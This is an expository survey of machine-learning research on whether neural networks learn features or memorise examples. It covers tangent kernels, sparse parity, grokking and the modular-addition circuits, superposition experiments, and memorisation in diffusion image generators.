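K(x, x′) = h(x)h(x′) + v²(x_1x′_1 + x_2x′_2)

Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, each +1 or −1, the correct answer is always the first number, and all three weights start at 0.1. Before training, the kernel gives the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) a similarity of zero. Training takes v and w_1 to about 1 and w_2 to about 0, which raises the similarity between the two inputs to about 1. The similarity rises because the hidden unit has stopped responding to the second number, which doesn't affect the answer.

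Courtois and colleagues point out that in larger networks whose last layer just takes a weighted sum, the gradient with respect to that layer's weights is the vector of activations in the last hidden layer. The tangent kernel therefore includes the inner product of the hidden activations for the two inputs being compared. Any features in that hidden layer are part of the similarity, so the theorem can't show that the network works by similarity instead of by features.

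Another difficulty is that Domingos's weights depend on the input x, as he notes, whereas in an ordinary kernel machine each training example has the same weight for every new input. If such weights could vary freely, any function could be written in this form by giving one example the weight f(x)/P(x, x_1) and all the others zero. Domingos's weights aren't free, since they come from the history of training, but we learn very little from the form of the sum alone. Courtois and colleagues find the dependence on x hard to interpret. They prefer to stop at the formula with the integral, and observe that the network's rate of change at each moment is exactly a kernel machine.

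*On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (2021) removes the dependence under an extra assumption. If no training example's error e_i changes sign during training, every weight can be a constant +1 or −1. But the kernel then includes the sizes of the errors, so it depends instead on how training went for each example.

### Whether such a model can extrapolate

Domingos goes further and argues that deep learning relies on predefined features after all, namely the gradients of a predefined function, and that gradient descent merely selects among them. He describes the weights of a trained network as a superposition of its training examples. He also thinks the theorem helps explain why networks often fail on inputs far from any training example, since ordinary kernel methods do the same when inputs have many dimensions.

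The argument depends on the kernel being "predefined", which is only partly true. An engineer chooses the architecture, but the gradients depend on the weights, which training determines. Domingos says the path kernel helps against the curse of dimensionality because inputs that are far apart can have similar gradients, as the peaks of a sine wave do. Defenders of learned features would explain the usefulness of features in much the same way.

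Courtois and colleagues tested his claim about extrapolation on a task with a simple exact solution, filling in the outline of a shape. A program can do this by moving along each row and counting outline pixels, since it is inside the shape when the count is odd. They trained a U-Net, a standard image-to-image network, on 10,000 shapes. The overlap between its answers and the correct ones reached 99.80%, and it handled some tricky new shapes. On a much more intricate shape, however, the overlap fell to 51%, so the network had evidently not learned the counting rule.

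They then reduced the task to a single row of 128 pixels, built a network that could represent the rule exactly, and trained it on 10,000 rows with ten marks each. When its layers were wide enough, it learned the rule, and its error on rows with twenty marks was about 10^−7. A slight change to the architecture stopped it from converging. A larger version learned an approximation, with an error of about 10^−3 on rows with ten marks and 10^−2 on rows with twenty.

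Courtois and colleagues conclude that networks learn only by similarity and that nothing guarantees they will extrapolate. They seem right that extrapolation isn't guaranteed, but learning by similarity doesn't explain why one network found the exact rule. Some of their experiments used optimisers that the theorem doesn't cover, but this network was trained with plain gradient descent. Each input was a row of 64 positions with two marks, and the network had to report whether the middle position lay between them. After training on 1,024 examples, it was right on all 2,016 possible rows, although plain distance between rows predicts the answer poorly. The theorem applies to this network as much as to one that fails, so we can't use it to predict which networks will extrapolate.

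### When the similarity measure stays fixed

Domingos's reading fits one special case well. If the tangent kernel hardly changes during training, then the network really is an ordinary kernel machine, with a similarity measure that was in place before it received any data. Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that this happens in the limit of infinitely wide layers, given a standard way of scaling the random starting weights. They called the fixed kernel the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. In this regime a straight-line approximation around the starting weights w_0 describes the network throughout training:

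f_w(x) ≈ f_{w_0}(x) + (w − w_0) · ∇f_{w_0}(x)

Very wide networks behave like this because each hidden unit needs to change very little during training. Suppose the last hidden layer has a million units, each contributing to the output with a weight of about 0.001, positive or negative. To raise the output by 1, every activation need only move by 0.001 in the helpful direction, since 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 1. The output changes substantially while each unit still responds to almost exactly the same things as before, so a unit that detects ears would have to be there by chance at the start.

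*NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, an essay on an online forum, uses this argument to question the NTK as a model of real networks. One commenter objected that a feature may be a combination of many units. The author conceded that some combinations do change noticeably, such as the one that follows the output, but expected that almost all others wouldn't. The author also cites an experiment that compared ordinary networks with kernel machines built from their own tangent kernels at the start of training. The kernel machines were less accurate by 0.5% on handwritten digits, 13% on CIFAR and 18% on part of ImageNet. Making the networks much wider narrowed the gap, as the theory predicts. Ordinary networks on harder tasks evidently aren't in the fixed-kernel regime, but these figures don't rule out that a better fixed kernel could match their accuracy.

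### Finding three bits among a hundred

Mathematicians can settle that question for some artificial tasks. The standard example is sparse parity, where each input is a row of random bits, written as +1 or −1, and the label is the product of a few of them. If each input has 100 bits and three of them set the label, the learner has to use labelled examples to find the right triple among 161,700 possibilities.

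About 30 examples contain enough information to identify the correct triple. Each label agrees with a wrong triple half the time, so each new example eliminates about half of the wrong triples that remain. Identifying one triple among 161,700 takes about 17 bits of information (log₂ 161,700), and after 30 examples the chance that any wrong triple still fits all the labels is about 0.015%. A program that checked every triple would need few examples but a lot of computation.

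The task is hard because a partly correct guess is no more accurate than a completely wrong one. If the right bits are 1, 2 and 3, a guess of 1, 2 and 4 is correct exactly half the time, the same as a guess with three wrong bits. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains that any two different parities are uncorrelated over random inputs, so a learner can't improve a guess one bit at a time by watching its accuracy.

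Similarity across all 100 bits is almost useless here. Among 1,000 stored examples, the nearest one to a new input differs from it in about 34 bits, and copying its label gives the right answer between 51% and 52% of the time. If the program compared only the three relevant bits, it would always be right once it had stored an example of each of their eight patterns, which takes about 22 examples on average.

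The same weakness affects every fixed kernel that treats all bits alike. With *m* examples, a kernel machine's predictions are always a combination of *m* functions, one for each stored example. The 161,700 parities are mutually uncorrelated, so if we add up the share of each parity's variance that the best combination captures, the total is at most *m*. A kernel that treats all bits alike gives no triple an advantage on average, so its expected share of the right one is at most *m*/161,700. With 1,000 examples that limit is 0.6%, and reaching half would take at least 80,850.

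A network can devote all its hidden units to the few inputs that matter. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) begins with a network of eight hidden units that computes the product of three relevant bits out of 100. Each unit adds up the three bits with a different one of the eight possible patterns of plus and minus signs, ignores the other 97 bits, and cubes the result. The output adds or subtracts each cube according to the product of its signs. All the terms cancel except those containing the product of the three bits, so the output is always +48 or −48, with the same sign as that product.

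Kou and colleagues then prove that training finds something close to this. With *d* input bits and *k* relevant ones, the number of units their network needs depends on *k* but not on *d*, and training takes about d^(k−1) examples. For three relevant bits out of 100, that is about 10,000 examples, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. An earlier guarantee by Barak and colleagues required about d^(k+1), or 100 million. Methods based on the neural tangent kernel need a width that grows as a power of *d*, with an exponent proportional to *k*. However, Kou and colleagues use an activation function that raises its input to the power *k*, which suits a product of *k* bits unusually well. They also use only the sign of each gradient entry and ignore entries that are too small.

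Gradient training is also limited because it learns from averages over many examples. Theorists study such methods as statistical query algorithms, which can use only approximate averages. Since every wrong triple predicts no better than chance, any algorithm of this kind needs on the order of d^k queries at a constant noise level, whatever the architecture. Kou and colleagues count each example as *d* queries per hidden unit, so their result matches this limit up to logarithmic factors. The network therefore needs fewer examples than a symmetric fixed kernel as *d* grows, but still far more than the 30 or so that are enough to determine the answer.

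Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on problems with up to 30 bits and four relevant ones. Given a suitable learning rate, every kind solved every problem in at least a fifth of the runs. Accuracy usually stayed near chance for a long time and then rose suddenly. The analysis shows that the gradient is slightly larger for the relevant bits from the start, and that training steadily amplifies this difference long before it shows up in the error rate. A random search could also produce a sudden rise, but it would sometimes succeed early, and none of a million runs did.

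A kernel machine can do the same if it can change its similarity measure. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) uses recursive feature machines, which have a kernel of the form K(Wx, Wx′). The matrix W initially weights all inputs equally. After each fit, the algorithm changes W to stretch the input space along the directions that affect its predictions, then fits again. When three of 50 bits were relevant, the algorithm identified them from 5,000 examples within five rounds. There are 19,600 possible triples of bits, so a fixed symmetric kernel would be expected to capture at most about a quarter of the label's variance with that many examples. The resulting model is a weighted sum over training examples and has also learned features, so the two descriptions are compatible.

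### An advantage for any distribution of inputs

These results assume that the inputs are uniformly random bits, and theorists had proved other advantages of learned features only for similarly specific distributions. Vitaly Feldman, Pritish Kamath and Nathan Srebro asked in 2026 whether the advantage remains when the learner must succeed on every input distribution. They measured fixed features by dimension complexity, the smallest number of features, chosen in advance, such that each rule in a class has a weighted sum of them with the correct sign on every input.

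*A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (Patel, 2026) found a class of rules that statistical query algorithms can learn efficiently even though its dimension complexity is large. The algorithm in the proof was not a neural network, but *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, October 2026) proved that a two-layer ReLU network can learn the same class. Each rule in this class takes an input of *m* blocks of m² bits each. For every block, the rule specifies the values that some of the bits must have, and the label is positive if at least one block has all its specified values.

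Training has two stages. The first is a single step on the hidden layer, with random noise added to each hidden unit separately for every example. By chance, the noise leaves some units active on only a handful of positive examples. For such a unit, the step adds 1 to the weight of every bit value that occurs in any of those examples. On a new input, the unit's activation then falls with the number of bit values that appear in none of those examples, so the unit counts mismatches. The second stage trains only the output weights. These counters are features by any ordinary definition, but each one is also derived from a few particular training examples.

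Training to an error rate of at most ε takes time at most exp(C·m^(2/3)·log²(m/ε)), whereas any fixed set of features must have at least 2^(cm) members, where *C* and *c* are constants. As *m* grows, the minimum number of features eventually exceeds any fixed power of the limit on training time, but this may only happen for enormous inputs. If both constants were 1, the advantage would appear only once *m* passed 200 million, and the inputs would have more than 10^24 bits.

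The comparison also favours the network in some respects. Each hidden unit reads a single block, so the division into blocks is built into the architecture. The network is also allowed some errors, whereas the fixed features must represent every rule exactly. Barzilai leaves open whether ordinary stochastic gradient descent, without the added noise, can do as well. The paper is recent, and Barzilai discloses that generative AI helped to formalise its mathematical claims, so it would benefit from independent checking. If the proof holds, it answers Feldman and colleagues' question and shows that the advantage of learned features is not limited to uniformly random inputs.

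### Changed features and useful features

Göring, London and colleagues (2025) found in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* that researchers can't infer how much a network has learned from how far its representation moved during training. They distinguish the strength of feature learning, meaning how much the representation changes, from the quality of the features, meaning how much they improve predictions. They measure quality as the error of the network's neural tangent kernel (NTK) on new data minus the error of the trained network on the same data.

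By this measure, the features can be very good. On two families of artificial functions, networks began to outperform their NTKs by orders of magnitude after about 1,000 examples. One family consists of staircase functions, in which simpler parts help the network find more complicated ones. On CIFAR-10, the network and its NTK performed similarly up to about 10,000 examples.

To test measures of strength, Göring and colleagues trained networks on true labels and on shuffled ones. A measure that tracks useful learning should distinguish the two. The change in the tangent kernel did not distinguish them for an image network on CIFAR-10. On staircase functions it did, once there were about 3,000 examples, but the difference vanished when the team rescaled the network's output, even though rescaling had little effect on the test error. A measure based on the last hidden layer also failed. A measure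 of how many dimensions a layer uses for each feature distinguished the two in the first layer but not in deeper ones.

Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiment suggests that a network may have to reorganise its hidden layers to memorise arbitrary labels, just as it may to find a rule. A large change in the representation is therefore not evidence against memorisation. The parity results are compatible with this, because they show that the representation must change for the network to succeed but don't imply that every change helps. Göring and colleagues' finding doesn't count against evidence about a particular feature, because their networks were small and their measures summarise whole layers.

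It's less clear how much ordinary tasks depend on learned features. In an article in Communications of the ACM, Andrea Montanari says it is easy to construct examples where networks succeed and all kernel methods fail, and he suspects that practical success comes from a mixture of the two mechanisms. Mikhail Belkin replies that such examples don't show "that real neural networks in practice compute those things". Boix-Adsera and colleagues, who include Belkin, compared kernels on 120 tables of data, such as medical records or survey answers. Their learned kernel averaged 85.2% accuracy, and the fixed kernel it started from averaged 83.7%. Learned features can make the difference between success and failure, as they do for parity, but they seem to bring a modest improvement on many everyday problems.

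None of these proofs requires the learned features to mean anything to a person. The features in sparse parity are meaningful because a researcher chose the three bits that the network has to find. Even there, no single unit in Kou and colleagues' eight-unit solution computes the parity. The output layer produces it by combining the units. Other tasks have many equally good solutions. Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained two versions of their method on the same examples of modular addition, and both reached 100% accuracy on new sums with different learned features.

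## Small networks that can either memorise or learn a rule

Small mathematical tasks make it easier to check whether a network has learned a rule, because the researcher picks the rule and can list every possible input. Nobody can write down the rule for recognising cats in photographs. The most popular task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and we subtract 113 from any total of 113 or more, so 40 + 90 = 17. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs to add. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 41 comes after 40. It trains on some of the pairs and has to work out the answers for the rest.

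The crudest form of similarity-weighted prediction, copying the answer of the most similar stored sum, would get every new sum wrong. The stored sums most similar to 40 + 90 share one of its symbols, such as 40 + 91 or 12 + 90, and none of them has the same answer as 40 + 90. A network that fills in the blanks correctly must therefore relate the sums to each other in some other way, and the table is small enough for researchers to find out how.

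### Test accuracy that arrives late

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of this kind. A transformer is a network design for sequences of symbols, in which attention layers pass information between positions and ordinary hidden layers process it. In their most extreme run, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. Its accuracy on that half was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half improved very little until about 100,000 steps, so up to then the network appeared able only to memorise. It took nearly a million steps to become close to perfect on that half. Power and colleagues called this late jump grokking.

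The wait depends heavily on the amount of training data. When networks learned to combine rearrangements of five objects from 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the table from the training set lengthened the median wait by 40–50%. With much larger training sets, training and test accuracy tended to rise together. When the operation was x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, networks memorised their training set but did not learn the rule within the time allowed, even with 95% of the table.

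### Addition as rotation

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what such a network computes once it generalises. The researchers trained a transformer with one attention layer and one hidden layer of 512 units on about 3,800 sums modulo 113, or 30% of all such sums. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, and test accuracy followed after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set).

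The trained network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. For a frequency w = 2πk/113, where *k* is a whole number, its first layer represents *a* by the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for *b*. The attention layer and the hidden layer then combine the pairs according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

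The output layer gives each candidate answer *c* the score

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

The cosine peaks at 1 when the angle is zero and repeats every full turn, so the score is highest when *c* equals *a* + *b* or differs from it by a multiple of 113. The network therefore needs no separate step to subtract 113.

An ordinary clock is small enough to do this by hand. The modulus is 12 and each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 9 + 5 becomes 270° plus 150°. The cosines of these angles are 0 and −0.866, and the sines are −1 and 0.5. The identities give

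cos(sum) = 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(sum) = (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866

Two o'clock is at 60°, with cosine 0.5 and sine 0.866, so candidate 2 scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.866 × 0.866 = 1. Candidate 3 scores 0.866, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1, so the answer is 2.

With 113 numbers on the circle, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from the right answer's score of 1. The network in the main experiment used five circles, with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up their scores. Each circle arranges the numbers in a different order, so a wrong answer that scores well on one usually scores badly on another. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than about 2.6.

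The evidence for this account is unusually strong. A sum of five such cosines explains 95% of the variance in the network's scores over every combination of *a*, *b* and *c*. Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the hidden layer, where, by their account, only ten directions matter, one for the cosine and one for the sine of w(a+b) on each circle. Deleting everything except those ten directions halved the loss, while deleting only those ten made the loss worse than that of uniform guessing. The inputs and labels contained no angles, so the network learned these features without direct supervision, and it depends on them for its answers.

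### The rule forms before the jump

Nanda and colleagues knew the finished algorithm, so they could look for it at earlier points in training. One of their tests removed the five frequencies from the network's output and measured the loss on the training sums. This should raise the loss only slightly if the network has memorised its answers, because memorised answers are spread over all frequencies, but should raise it a lot if the network relies on the rule.

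| Epochs | Loss on training sums | Loss on test sums | Loss on training sums without the five frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | Stays low | Stays high | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Stays low | Drops suddenly | Levels off |

In the middle period, the network's accuracy hardly changed, but its answers to the training sums depended increasingly on the rule. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on this work, explains that the memorised solution was still adding noise that drowned out the rule on new sums. Test accuracy jumped when training removed the memorised part. Nanda and colleagues attribute the removal to weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every training step and so favours the rule, because the rule solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does. The same network therefore contained both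 a memorised solution and a general one for several thousand epochs.

Weight decay is probably not the whole explanation. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without it or some other form of regularisation, but Power and colleagues' million-step run used no weight decay. The tests also use frequencies taken from the finished network, so they can show afterwards when it learned the rule but can't predict when a new network will grok.

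The delay alone is weak evidence about whether a model has learned features. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression and in kernel methods such as Gaussian processes. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it in image, language and molecule tasks and eliminated it in algorithmic tasks. They attribute it to a mismatch between how training loss and test loss depend on the size of the weights. The evidence that the modular-addition network learned a rule comes from the weights and the interventions, and it would be just as strong if the network had generalised immediately.

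### Other ways to add

Some networks add differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of transformer on addition modulo 59. Both represented the numbers as points on circles. The standard transformer used the Clock algorithm, their name for the procedure that Nanda and colleagues had found. The other had its attention fixed at a constant, which made it harder to multiply the two inputs together, as the Clock algorithm requires. It used a different procedure, which they named Pizza.

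The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers. On an ordinary clock, the midpoint between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7, halfway between the centre and the rim. Doubling 7 gives 14, which is 2 o'clock. The trouble comes with numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The formula for the score contains this weakness as an extra factor:

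|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The first factor shrinks towards zero as *a* and *b* approach opposite sides of the circle. When Zhong and colleagues cut the second network down to a single circle, this formula explained about 99% of the variance in its output, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. Accuracy with one circle was 32.8%, and the failures occurred at particular values of *a* − *b*, as the formula predicts. Accuracy with three circles was 91.4%, because two numbers opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on the next. Each circle is a general procedure that fails on a predictable set of inputs, and the network compensates by combining several circles.

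Later work disagrees somewhat about how much the algorithms differ. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that in earlier studies, one-layer networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that the Pizza representation is a flattened version of a doughnut-shaped surface that other networks learn, so the solutions belong to one family. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies that found the circle. So a probe that detected the circle would identify the feature correctly but would not show which algorithm the network runs on it.

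### Directions for examples and directions for features

In modular addition, the memorised solution is mostly a residue, whatever remains after the rule has been accounted for. An experiment at the AI company Anthropic made memorisation itself visible. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, studied superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units by giving them directions that overlap. Their artificial inputs were lists of 10,000 numbers, of which only about ten on average differed from zero, and each of the 10,000 numbers counts as one feature. The network had to compress the list into two numbers and then rebuild it:

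h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The network can't represent all 10,000 features with two numbers, so it has to neglect most of them. After training on a handful of examples, the directions of the features looked randomly scattered, but the compressed vectors *h* of the training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. After training on many thousands of examples, the directions of five features formed a pentagon, and the network largely ignored the other 9,995.

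To measure the change, they calculated how much of the available space each example had to itself:

D_i = ‖h_i‖² / Σ_j (ĥ_i · h_j)²

Here h_i is the compressed vector of example *i*, ĥ_i is the same vector scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all examples, including *i*. An example with its own direction has a value of 1, and the value falls as other examples share that direction. For *T* examples spread evenly around a circle, it is 2/T. A matching formula gives a value for each feature. On small training sets, each example had a value of 2/T and the features had very small values. On large ones, five features had large values and all other values were very small. In between, the geometry was messy and the test error showed double descent, even though the labels contained no noise.

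Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, repeated the experiment and found the same stages at different training set sizes. The network stopped storing individual examples at about 100 examples, compared with about 700 in the original, and switched to representing features at 20,000 instead of 5,000. Neither Jermyn nor the original researchers could explain the difference. Jermyn also varied how often each feature occurred, and found that networks switched to features once each one had appeared roughly ten times. When he repeated a single example five times in a training set of 30,000, the network represented that example and four features as directions, but no longer represented the fifth feature.

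Henighan and colleagues chose the set-up to show the effect as strongly as possible, and they call the resulting theory of memorisation naive. The features were also given in advance, as the separate entries of the input, and the network was trained to reproduce them. The experiment therefore tests what a network uses its limited space for, and it cannot show whether a network would discover features that nobody supplied.

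### A rule with exceptions

Memorising helps with many real tasks. English verbs mostly form the past tense by adding "-ed", but nobody can work out "went" from "go". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) presents a simplified version of this situation that can be solved mathematically. Each input is a list of *d* random numbers. With probability 1 − ε, its label follows a rule: the sign of a fixed weighted sum of the inputs. With probability ε, the label is set by a coin toss, and the example is called a fact. The learner sees *n* labelled examples without knowing which are facts. It has to reproduce the label of every fact in the training set and also apply the rule to new inputs.

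These facts are indistinguishable from label noise during training. The scoring is new because the model must also reproduce the odd labels, whereas research on noisy labels usually requires only good predictions on new inputs. A linear model that learned the rule exactly would get half the facts wrong, since random labels agree with the rule half the time. Farné and colleagues found no amount of regularisation at which a linear model did reasonably well on both the rule and the facts.

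Kernel machines can do both. In many dimensions, two independent random inputs are almost at right angles, so their normalised inner product ρ is close to 0, whereas an input compared with itself has ρ = 1. The performance of a kernel K(ρ) then depends on just two numbers:

μ_1² = K′(0), μ_⋆² = K(1) − K(0) − K′(0)

The first measures how fast similarity grows as two inputs begin to align, which is the part a linear rule needs. The second measures the extra similarity that an input has only to itself. It allows the machine to store one label without disturbing its predictions elsewhere, much like the narrow spikes in Mitra's nearest-neighbour program. For machines fitted by squared error, the best balance is

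(μ_⋆/μ_1)² = π/(2(1−ε)²) − 1

This is 0.94 if a tenth of the labels are facts and 5.3 if half are, so more facts require a larger storing part. At the best balance, a machine with almost no regularisation reproduces every fact and applies the rule as well as any of these machines can, even one tuned for the rule alone. When a tenth of the labels are facts and there are slightly more than two examples per dimension, its error on new inputs is 20.8%, compared with a minimum of 20.1% for any method. If the storing part is too small, the machine can get the rule right only by forgetting some facts, and if it is too large, the machine learns the rule less reliably.

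Memorising facts while learning a rule may make error fall more slowly when data are plentiful. As *n* grows, the error of these machines falls in proportion to √(d/n), while that of the best possible method falls in proportion to d/n. Farné and colleagues don't know whether any network can reach the faster rate and still remember the facts.

Their results show that one function with one set of weights can both memorise the training data and learn the rule. This doesn't require learned features, because these kernels are fixed before training and the rule is simple enough for them to capture.

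For photographs, learned features did make a difference. Farné and colleagues labelled CIFAR10 cats +1 and dogs −1, and gave 1,228 cars random labels. They trained image networks on the mixture, froze the hidden layers and refitted only the last layer with varying amounts of regularisation. With random, untrained hidden layers, the version that best told new cats from new dogs got a substantial share of the car labels wrong. With the hidden layers of a trained four-layer network, the best version was considerably more accurate on new cats and dogs and still reproduced every car label. This test may have been easier than it sounds, because the images to memorise were all cars and the rule was about cats and dogs, whereas an irregular verb looks much like a regular one.

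### Whether memorising or generalising is faster

Whether a network memorises first seems to depend more on speed than on capacity. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers of many sizes on half of the table for division modulo various primes. They measured generalising time as the number of epochs a network took to reach 99% accuracy on the unseen half, and memorising time as the number of epochs a network of the same size took to fit an equal amount of randomly labelled data, which has no rule to learn.

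They estimated that their networks can store about 0.785 bits per parameter, using a method others had developed to measure how much language models memorise. For the prime 113, the training half of the table contains about 43,000 bits if we treat the answers as random, so memorising it takes about 55,000 parameters. The smallest networks that solved the task had slightly fewer parameters than that, so they must have stored something more compact than the list of answers, which is the kind of compression Freeborn looks for.

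Networks somewhat larger than that had enough capacity to memorise, but they generalised without any delay. Memorising was too slow for them. If *f* is the fraction of a network's capacity that the data would fill, the memorising time in Song and Ye's measurements was about

12 × e^(11.1f) epochs

A network with twice the necessary capacity would need about 3,100 epochs to memorise, and one with ten times the necessary capacity only about 37. The time needed to generalise also fell with size, but less steeply, so beyond a certain size memorising became faster than generalising and grokking began. Across ten primes, the size at which the two times were equal had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which grokking began. Grokking consistently began at a smaller size than this, typically about 32% smaller.

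Song and Ye then fitted curves to both times and extrapolated. The curves stopped crossing at a prime of about 168, which implies that no network of any size would consistently grok on larger tables. The prediction was roughly right. They still saw consistent grokking at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. The framework must be recalibrated for every training set-up, and their tests with different depths and starting weights were inconclusive. The generalising time also doesn't measure generalisation alone, because a network may be memorising at the same time.

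A similar competition occurs during in-context learning, where a network picks up a pattern from its input sequence without changing its weights. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from *K* Markov chains. A Markov chain is a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one, according to a table of probabilities. The network has two good ways to predict the next state. It can count what has followed the current state earlier in the same sequence, which works for any chain. Or it can identify which of the *K* training chains produced the sequence and use a stored copy of that chain's table, which requires less of the sequence but fails on new chains.

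Gibson and colleagues found separate circuits for the two strategies. In the counting circuit, the first attention layer looks up the previous state at each position, and the second finds earlier occurrences of the current state and retrieves the state that followed. In the memorising circuit, the second attention layer pools information from the whole sequence into a vector that identifies the chain, and later parts of the network use that vector to adjust the prediction. They traced these circuits by replacing one connection at a time with its average value and measuring how much the predictions changed.

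The outcome depended on *K*. With few chains, the network memorised them. With very many, it learned to count and kept doing so. At intermediate values of *K*, it learned to count first and gradually shifted to memorising, the reverse of the order in grokking. Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to which circuit forms faster, and the upper one to the network's limited capacity to store tables. Further training can therefore replace a general solution with a memorised one, as well as the reverse. The memorising circuit also fits poorly with the view that networks blend stored examples, because it stores the tables that generated the data, not the sequences themselves, and can handle new sequences from familiar chains.

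### How far small tasks carry over

A network trained on addition modulo 113 has symbols only for the numbers 0 to 112, so nobody can test it on larger ones. Every test sum is a new pair of numbers that it saw in training. So although the modular-addition circuit passes the tests for decoding and intervention about as well as anything in the field, it provides little evidence about whether a learned rule holds under unfamiliar conditions.

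It also helped that researchers already knew the trigonometry. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that other modular operations are harder to analyse because not all of them have a known analytical algorithm to look for. Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks on this one task. They add that larger models use more and bigger circuits to solve much harder problems.

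These experiments show that ordinary training can produce a compact rule from meaningless symbols, and that one network can hold both a rule and memorised answers. They don't show how often this happens in large models. The text or photographs used to train a large model contain many partial regularities mixed with isolated facts, and there is no list of the rules it should learn. Even in these tiny tasks, the balance between rules and memorisation changed with the amount of data, the size of the network and the training settings, so it would be risky to assume that any one result describes a model millions of times larger.

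## Image generators, where the memorising solution is known exactly

Researchers know the rule a network should learn for modular addition, but not for image generation. They can, however, write down exactly what an image generator would compute if it memorised its training images by fitting them perfectly, and measure how far a trained network departs from that.

Diffusion models are the dominant kind of image generator. During training, a program adds random noise to every pixel of an image and trains the network to recover the original. It repeats this with many images and noise levels. To generate a new image, the program starts from pure noise. The network predicts a noise-free image, the program moves the noisy image part of the way towards that prediction, and the two steps repeat at lower and lower noise levels until no noise remains.

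### The exact optimum

Let x_1 to x_N be the training images. The program picks one at random and adds to each pixel an independent random number from a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, the noise level. The network receives only the noisy result x. Any training image x_i could have produced it, if the noise happened to equal the difference x − x_i, and the probability of such noise is proportional to exp(−‖x − x_i‖²/2s²). The probability that x came from x_i is therefore

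w_i(x) = exp(−‖x − x_i‖²/2s²) / Σ_j exp(−‖x − x_j‖²/2s²)

If the network predicts the image m, its expected squared error is Σ_i w_i(x) ‖m − x_i‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives the best prediction:

m(x) = Σ_i w_i(x) x_i

The best possible network would therefore output an average of its training images, weighted towards those closest to the noisy input. This is similarity-weighted prediction using plain pixel distance, with no learned features.

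Suppose each "image" is a single number, the training images are 0 and 1, and the noisy value is 0.6. At *s* = 1 the weights are nearly equal, 0.475 on 0 and 0.525 on 1, so the prediction is 0.525. At *s* = 0.1 the weight on 1 is 0.99995. The table shows a whole run that starts from 0.6 at *s* = 1. Each step halves the noise level and moves the value halfway to the prediction.

| Noise level | Current value | Prediction |
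|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.525 |
| 0.5 | 0.562 | 0.562 |
| 0.25 | 0.562 | 0.731 |
| 0.125 | 0.646 | 0.9999 |
| 0.0625 | 0.823 | 1.0000 |

The value ends at 1, as does any value that starts above 0.5. Any value that starts below 0.5 ends at 0, so this generator has only two possible outputs. The early predictions are blends of the two training images, but as the noise falls, the nearer one gets more weight, which pulls the value even closer to it. With real photographs, the process also ends in a copy of a training image.

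A classifier can fit every training label and still predict well, as Mitra's nearest-neighbour program does. Marion and Wu (2026) point out in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that a diffusion model can't do the equivalent, because one that reaches the minimum of its training loss produces only copies of its training images. A model that generates new images must therefore have missed that minimum, and the puzzle is why it misses in a way that yields sensible pictures.

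### When trained networks copy

*Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (Dodson, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared two networks of the same design, one trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and the other on 50,000. The researchers counted a generated image as a copy if it was less than a third as far from the nearest training image as from the second nearest. By this test, 92.2% of the first network's images were copies, and none of the second's were.

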